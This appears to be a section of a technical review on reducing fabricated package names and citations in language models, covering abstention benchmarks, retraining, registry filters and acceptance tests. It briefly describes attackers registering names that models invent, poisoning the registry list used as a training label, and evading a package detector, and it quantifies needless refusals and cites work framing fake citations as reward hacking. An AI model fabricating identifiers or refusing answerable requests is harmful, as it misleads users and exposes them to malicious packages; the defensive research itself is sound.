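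*KGHaluBench* (2026) shows the value of counting accurate answers, false answers and abstentions separately. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both gave accurate descriptions for 38.8% of the things they were asked about, but Llama gave false ones for 30.0% and Gemma for 58.7%, because Llama abstained far more often. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 may abstain too often, since each declined about half of the questions.

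A model can have a low error rate because it judges well when to answer or because it is cautious in general, and distinguishing the two requires testing it on answerable questions. In *PhantomBench*, Llama 3.1 8B gave false answers about invented concepts 7.3% of the time, compared with 73.3% for Gemma 3, but models that abstained often on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) found the opposite problem in a model that runs on users' own devices. The model refused only 0.7% of answerable questions but made up answers to 69.1% of questions with false premises.

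It is also hard to decide which questions a model should decline. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) distinguishes questions nobody could answer with the tools available from questions a particular model can't answer, and calls the second kind an open problem for benchmark design. A request for a package that doesn't exist is easier to score, because any name the model gives is wrong. The `huggingface-cli` case was harder to score, because the user needed a real package and the model didn't give its name.

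### Training against a recurring name

A confidence threshold helps only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. Suppose a model gives the same false package name in 95% of runs and is 95% confident in it. Under the rule, the model should answer even at *t* = 0.9. Its confidence implies an expected score of (0.95 − 0.9)/0.1 = 0.5 points, but each false answer loses 9 points.

Asking the model again doesn't help much either. Kalai and colleagues had each of four leading models answer twice and abstain if its two answers disagreed. This reduced errors overall, but the false name in this example would appear in both answers about 90% of the time.

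The training data needs examples in which the model recognises the subject but gives an identifier that doesn't exist. Developers could collect these by asking the model for packages in several wordings, keeping the names that recur, and checking which are missing from the registry. Where the model can't reliably name the right package, they would replace its answer with one that expresses uncertainty about the name.

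These examples also need matching real ones, or the model may simply learn to refuse package questions. The question pairs that Itai and colleagues built for their steering experiments are a guide to matching the wording, since they differ only in the entity's name. But those pairs contrast a real subject with a fictional one, so training on them would mainly teach a model to abstain when the subject is unfamiliar. For a recurring fabrication, both questions should be about well-known companies, with the package name the model usually gives being real for one company and false for the other.

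A small rate of needless refusal can cancel the benefit, because most requests have good answers. Suppose 50 of 1,000 requests lead to a recurring false name and the model answers the other 950 correctly. Training makes it refuse 80% of the first group and 10% of the second, so it avoids 40 fabrications but loses 95 right answers. The training is worthwhile only if the penalty for a fabrication is more than 95/40 ≈ 2.4 points, which corresponds to a threshold of about 0.70.

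Cheang and colleagues tested part of this recipe by tuning a model on associated errors about people, but it learned to refuse only a third of such questions. Package names might be easier, because many of the errors could follow one pattern, such as using a command's name as the package's name. But that pattern often gives the right package too. If nothing in the model's activations separates the right cases from the wrong ones, training can only make it memorise particular names or become more cautious in general. The final test should use companies that weren't in the training data, to show whether the model has learned anything more.

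Reinforcement learning has trouble correcting a false name that recurs across answers. If every answer in a group gives the same false name, all the rewards are equal, so the advantage *A* is zero and the model learns nothing from the error. Removing the division by the standard deviation doesn't help, because each reward still equals the mean. If the model abstains in 1% of runs and otherwise gives the false name, a group of eight answers has only about an 8% chance of containing an abstention to reward. If it abstains in 20% of runs, the chance is 83%.

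A developer could therefore start with labelled examples and use reinforcement learning only once the model abstains some of the time. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* reports that training on labelled abstentions first can help a model abstain when it should, if done carefully. Too much of this training would make the model abstain every time, and a group made up entirely of abstentions also has equal rewards. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) addresses this general kind of collapse.

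Some evidence suggests that this kind of training can reduce confident errors. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B was highly confident in many of its wrong answers, and TruthRL made such errors much less common. Wei and colleagues didn't separate errors about familiar subjects from the rest, so the improvement may have come mostly from the easier cases. They also didn't measure whether the model kept giving the same wrong answer.

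Penalising one false name may lead a model to produce another instead. When researchers banned the names that language models most often gave fictional characters, other names became common. The same could happen if training makes one package name less probable without making the model more likely to abstain. After training, a developer should therefore rerun the original prompts and count every false name, including the one penalised. Testing the model on equal numbers of real and nonexistent packages would also show how often it refuses needlessly. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) uses a similar test for general questions, with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable ones, including some about invented concepts.

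## Checking names against a registry or index

A false package name is easier to catch than most false claims, because anyone can look it up in PyPI's published list of packages. Developers can use such a list to label a model's answers for training, give the model real names before it answers, block unlisted names while it writes, or check the finished answer.

### Labelling answers for training

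In adaptive unlearning, a model trains on its own answers after a program has looked up the names in them. Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026) present the method in *LLM Ghostbusters* and test it on two open coding models from DeepSeek. The model writes code for a prompt, then lists the packages the code needs. A program looks up each name in a saved copy of PyPI's list and sorts the tokens into real names, fabricated names and everything else. Training then minimises

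*L* = 1.00 *L*(real) + 1.25 *L*(fabricated) + 1.00 *L*(rest)

The first and last terms are ordinary next-token losses, which make the real names more probable and keep the surrounding text stable. For a fabricated name, the loss works out as

*L*(fabricated) = ln(1 + *r*ᵝ)

where *r* is the name's current probability divided by its probability under the original model, and *β* sets the strength. With *β* = 1, the loss starts at 0.69 and falls to 0.10 once the name is a tenth as probable as before. After that there is little left to gain, so training mostly leaves the name alone. An older method, gradient ascent, keeps pushing a name down however rare it has become, which can damage other abilities.

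The model trains on the same answers several times before it writes new ones. When a prompt stops producing fabrications, or after five rounds, the model rewords it and the process continues. This helps when one false name replaces another, because a replacement that appears in the new answers is looked up too.

In the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of fabricated names fell from 21.2% to 2.6%, and the average score on four coding tests rose from 67.0% to 68.6%. In the 16-billion-parameter model, the share fell from 27.8% to 6.1%, but the coding average dropped from 77.4% to 73.2%. Gradient ascent reduced the larger model's share only to 13.8%, but with almost no loss of coding ability.

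The test was also fairly easy. Spracklen and colleagues trained on 20 tasks and tested on 40 rewordings of the same tasks, so the results show that the method works for new wordings but don't show whether it works for new tasks. The change also extended beyond packages. By a standard measure of how much a model's probabilities have changed, the smaller model's package answers changed about 18 times as much as its code, and its answers to general instructions changed about 12 times as much as its code.

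The lookup also rewards any listed name, whether or not the package suits the task. In one published example, training made the names of two nonexistent packages very improbable and two listed names more probable. One of the listed names was `wsgiref`, a module that comes with Python and doesn't need to be installed.

### When someone has registered the false name

If an attacker registers a name that the model fabricates, the next copy of the registry's list will include it. Training then reinforces the name it was supposed to suppress, without any warning. Spracklen and colleagues call this oracle poisoning and recommend auditing the list for such registrations before training.

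Only about 1% of the names in Churilov's data were registered as packages within six months, but an attacker would presumably pick the names that recur most. He also found that models suggest at least 23 names that once hosted malware, which the registries later removed. A list of registered packages saved while the malware was available would have included those names as real.

Checking names against an old list avoids recent attacks, but it labels every genuine package released since the list was made as a fabrication. It may be better to keep a dated record of the names the model fabricates. If a package appears after the model first produced its name, the developer could leave that name out of training until someone has reviewed the package. This wouldn't catch names that attackers registered before the record began.

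### Allowing only listed names

*PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the list while the model is writing. Once `pip install` appears in the output, a program sets the score of any token that can't lead to one of 706,618 listed names to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero.

In tests on five open models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, this cut the share of fabricated packages to zero, from between 3.3% and 8.4%, but answers took 7% to 28% longer. Scores on HumanEval, a coding test, didn't change, though its tasks rarely call for an install command. Fine-tuning on real package names, by contrast, lowered one model's HumanEval score from 72.6% to 45.7%.

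The filter guarantees only that a package exists. Suppose a model has written `[vendor]-` and gives a fabricated ending a probability of 90%. The other 10% goes to the only real package that starts this way, which does something unrelated. The filter raises that package's probability to 100%. Without the filter, the user would probably have seen an installation error, but now the wrong software installs normally. The model also can't abstain, because the filter allows only package names.

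The filter works only on `pip install` lines, not on import statements or files that list a project's dependencies. Install commands appeared in 7% of the output in the 2024 package study, so the filter would have missed most of the fabricated names. It also needs the model's scores, which companies don't usually give to users of closed models. Lanyado registered an empty package called `huggingface-cli` on PyPI, so a filter built from the full list would let that name through.

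### Looking names up before answering

A developer can instead search the registry first and put real package names in the prompt. Liu and colleagues found that this reduced DeepSeek-Coder's fabrication rate from 8.4% to 5.8%, but slightly raised Qwen2.5-Coder's, from 3.25% to 3.33%. Combining the search with a request to check and revise the answer cut CodeLlama's rate from 6.3% to 1.3%, but CodeLlama also named only 231 packages, down from 1,004.

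Web search seems to make fabricated citations much less common. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports that only 1–2% of the citations from chat assistants with search were hallucinated. In another study, five models released in 2026 fabricated 35.3% of biomedical references without search, although the two studies differed in what they asked for and how they counted errors.

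Search doesn't eliminate false citations. Some of the hallucinated citations were ones the assistants had selected from their search results. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) warns that a model connected to a database can still corrupt a record while processing it. One way to prevent this is to have the model choose a record and let ordinary software copy it into the answer.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* quotes much higher rates, 17% to 33%, for commercial legal research tools that search a case-law database before answering. The figures come from a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, who also counted answers that misstated the law or cited a real case that didn't support them, so the rate of invented cases must be lower.

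### Checking the finished answer

Checking identifiers after a model has written them works with any model, because the check needs only the text. Rao and colleagues turned their test for hallucinated web addresses into a tool, and three models used it to correct their own answers to 435 questions. The share of addresses that failed fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

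A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged, for up to 14 rounds. Having software delete flagged addresses would be safer than relying on the model to respond to the warning.

The tool also couldn't classify 10% to 20% of the addresses, often because a site blocked automated visits or required payment. Most of those pages probably exist, since the researchers checked a sample in a real browser and found 89% of them. Checking a page's content is even harder. For *Verified Misguidance* (2026), researchers tried to download every page cited by ten models with search, but succeeded for only 58.3% of the 396,670 addresses.

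A simple registry check misses fabricated package names that someone has registered. *Names Can Hurt*, from August 2026, adds a second check for coding models that run on a user's own machine. If a name is on PyPI, a classifier examines the name and the package's details, such as the number of maintainers and whether it links to GitHub. If either check flags a name, the model tries again at a higher temperature. After two failed attempts, a larger model takes over.

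With Llama 3.1 8B as the first model, 186 of 300 prompts passed on the first attempt. Another 28 passed on the second attempt and 14 more with the larger model, so 228 prompts (76%) ended without a flagged name. That figure includes any answer whose false names the detector missed.

The maintainer count and the GitHub link account for 82% of the classifier's weight, and a simple rule that flagged only packages with no listed maintainer and no GitHub link did just as well. An attacker could easily add a link, but the researchers didn't test attempts to evade the detector. The detector is also likely to flag new packages from honest developers. The larger model was a weak backup, fixing only 14 of 85 cases, probably because it was also a Llama model and often fabricated the same names. A model from another company might do better.

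*Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) attaches a probability to each warning. A name missing from PyPI gets about 0.98, while a recently registered package with no named author gets 0.30. A developer could block the first kind automatically and have a person review the second. The researchers set the 0.30 by judgement rather than measuring it.

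Hillah and colleagues tested the detector on code from six models. In 1,134 answers to ordinary programming tasks, they found no fabricated packages after allowing for packages whose import names differ from their install names. Of 600 answers to prompts about obscure or invented libraries, 244 contained a fabricated package. The check on package details added ten warnings, all about two registered packages that the prompts had mentioned by name. The researchers don't claim that either package is malicious, so it is unclear whether the extra check caught anything harmful.

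### What a lookup misses

Existence checks are weaker for citations than for packages, because a working DOI may lead to the wrong paper. Even comparing the title, authors and year with the record doesn't show whether the paper supports the claim it's cited for.

An index can also lack a real source. If a name is missing from PyPI, `pip install` will normally fail, so the check is nearly conclusive for that command, except at companies that keep private packages elsewhere. But a source missing from Crossref may be an old book chapter or a conference paper that nobody indexed. *CiteAudit* (2026) recommends searching the wider web for such sources.

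Rao and colleagues report that that system was 97% accurate on generated test cases and 90% accurate on real ones. Suppose a checker is right 90% of the time for both real and false references, and 20 of 1,000 references are false. It will catch 18 of the false ones but also flag 98 real ones, so about 84% of its warnings will be wrong. A failed lookup should therefore lead to a manual search rather than automatic deletion.

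### An acceptance test for a retrained model

Suppose a developer has trained a model to stop producing a recurring name and wants to know whether it worked. The first test should use the model without a filter or search tool, because these can hide fabrications that would return wherever someone uses the model without them. The prompts should include

- the old prompts that produced the recurring names
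- similar requests about companies and tasks that weren't in the training data
- requests for packages that don't exist
- requests for real but little-known packages whose names resemble the fabricated ones in length and form.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* uses a similar pairing for citations. Some of its questions are about well-indexed papers, while others have no correct citation, so any citation a model gives for those must be false.

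Each prompt needs many runs at the temperature users will have. If the old name never appears in 20 runs, its true probability could still be as high as 14%. After 100 runs without it, the limit is about 3%. Repeating one prompt gives little information about others, so the test also needs to cover many companies and packages.

The developer should then count correct names, real but wrong names, fabrications and abstentions separately. In the following invented example, each model receives 100 requests for rare real packages and 100 for packages that don't exist. Model A is the original model, except that it declines a random half of the requests it would have answered. Model B has learned to abstain more selectively.

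| Request and result | Original | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real package: correct | 70 | 35 | 68 |
| Real package: real but wrong | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Real package: fabricated | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Real package: abstained | 0 | 50 | 12 |
| No such package: fabricated | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| No such package: abstained | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| Fabrications per request | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Fabrications per name given | 56% | 56% | 39% |

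Models A and B both halve the fabrication rate per request, and their results are identical for packages that don't exist, so the developer needs the requests for real packages to tell them apart. Model A is no better than before at distinguishing real names from fabricated ones. The names it gives are just as likely to be fabricated, and it gives only half as many correct answers. Model B loses just two correct answers.

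The share of given names that are false isn't enough either, because a model that answered one easy request correctly and declined the other 199 would score 0%. Before the test, the developer should decide how many correct answers to give up to avoid false names, based on how much harm a false name would do.

After retraining, responses to the old prompts also need to be checked for the most common fabricated name, even if it differs from the old one. Suppose the old name appeared in 90 of 100 runs before retraining and in none afterwards, but a new false name now appears in 60. The fabrication rate has fallen by a third, but an attacker could still benefit from registering the new name.
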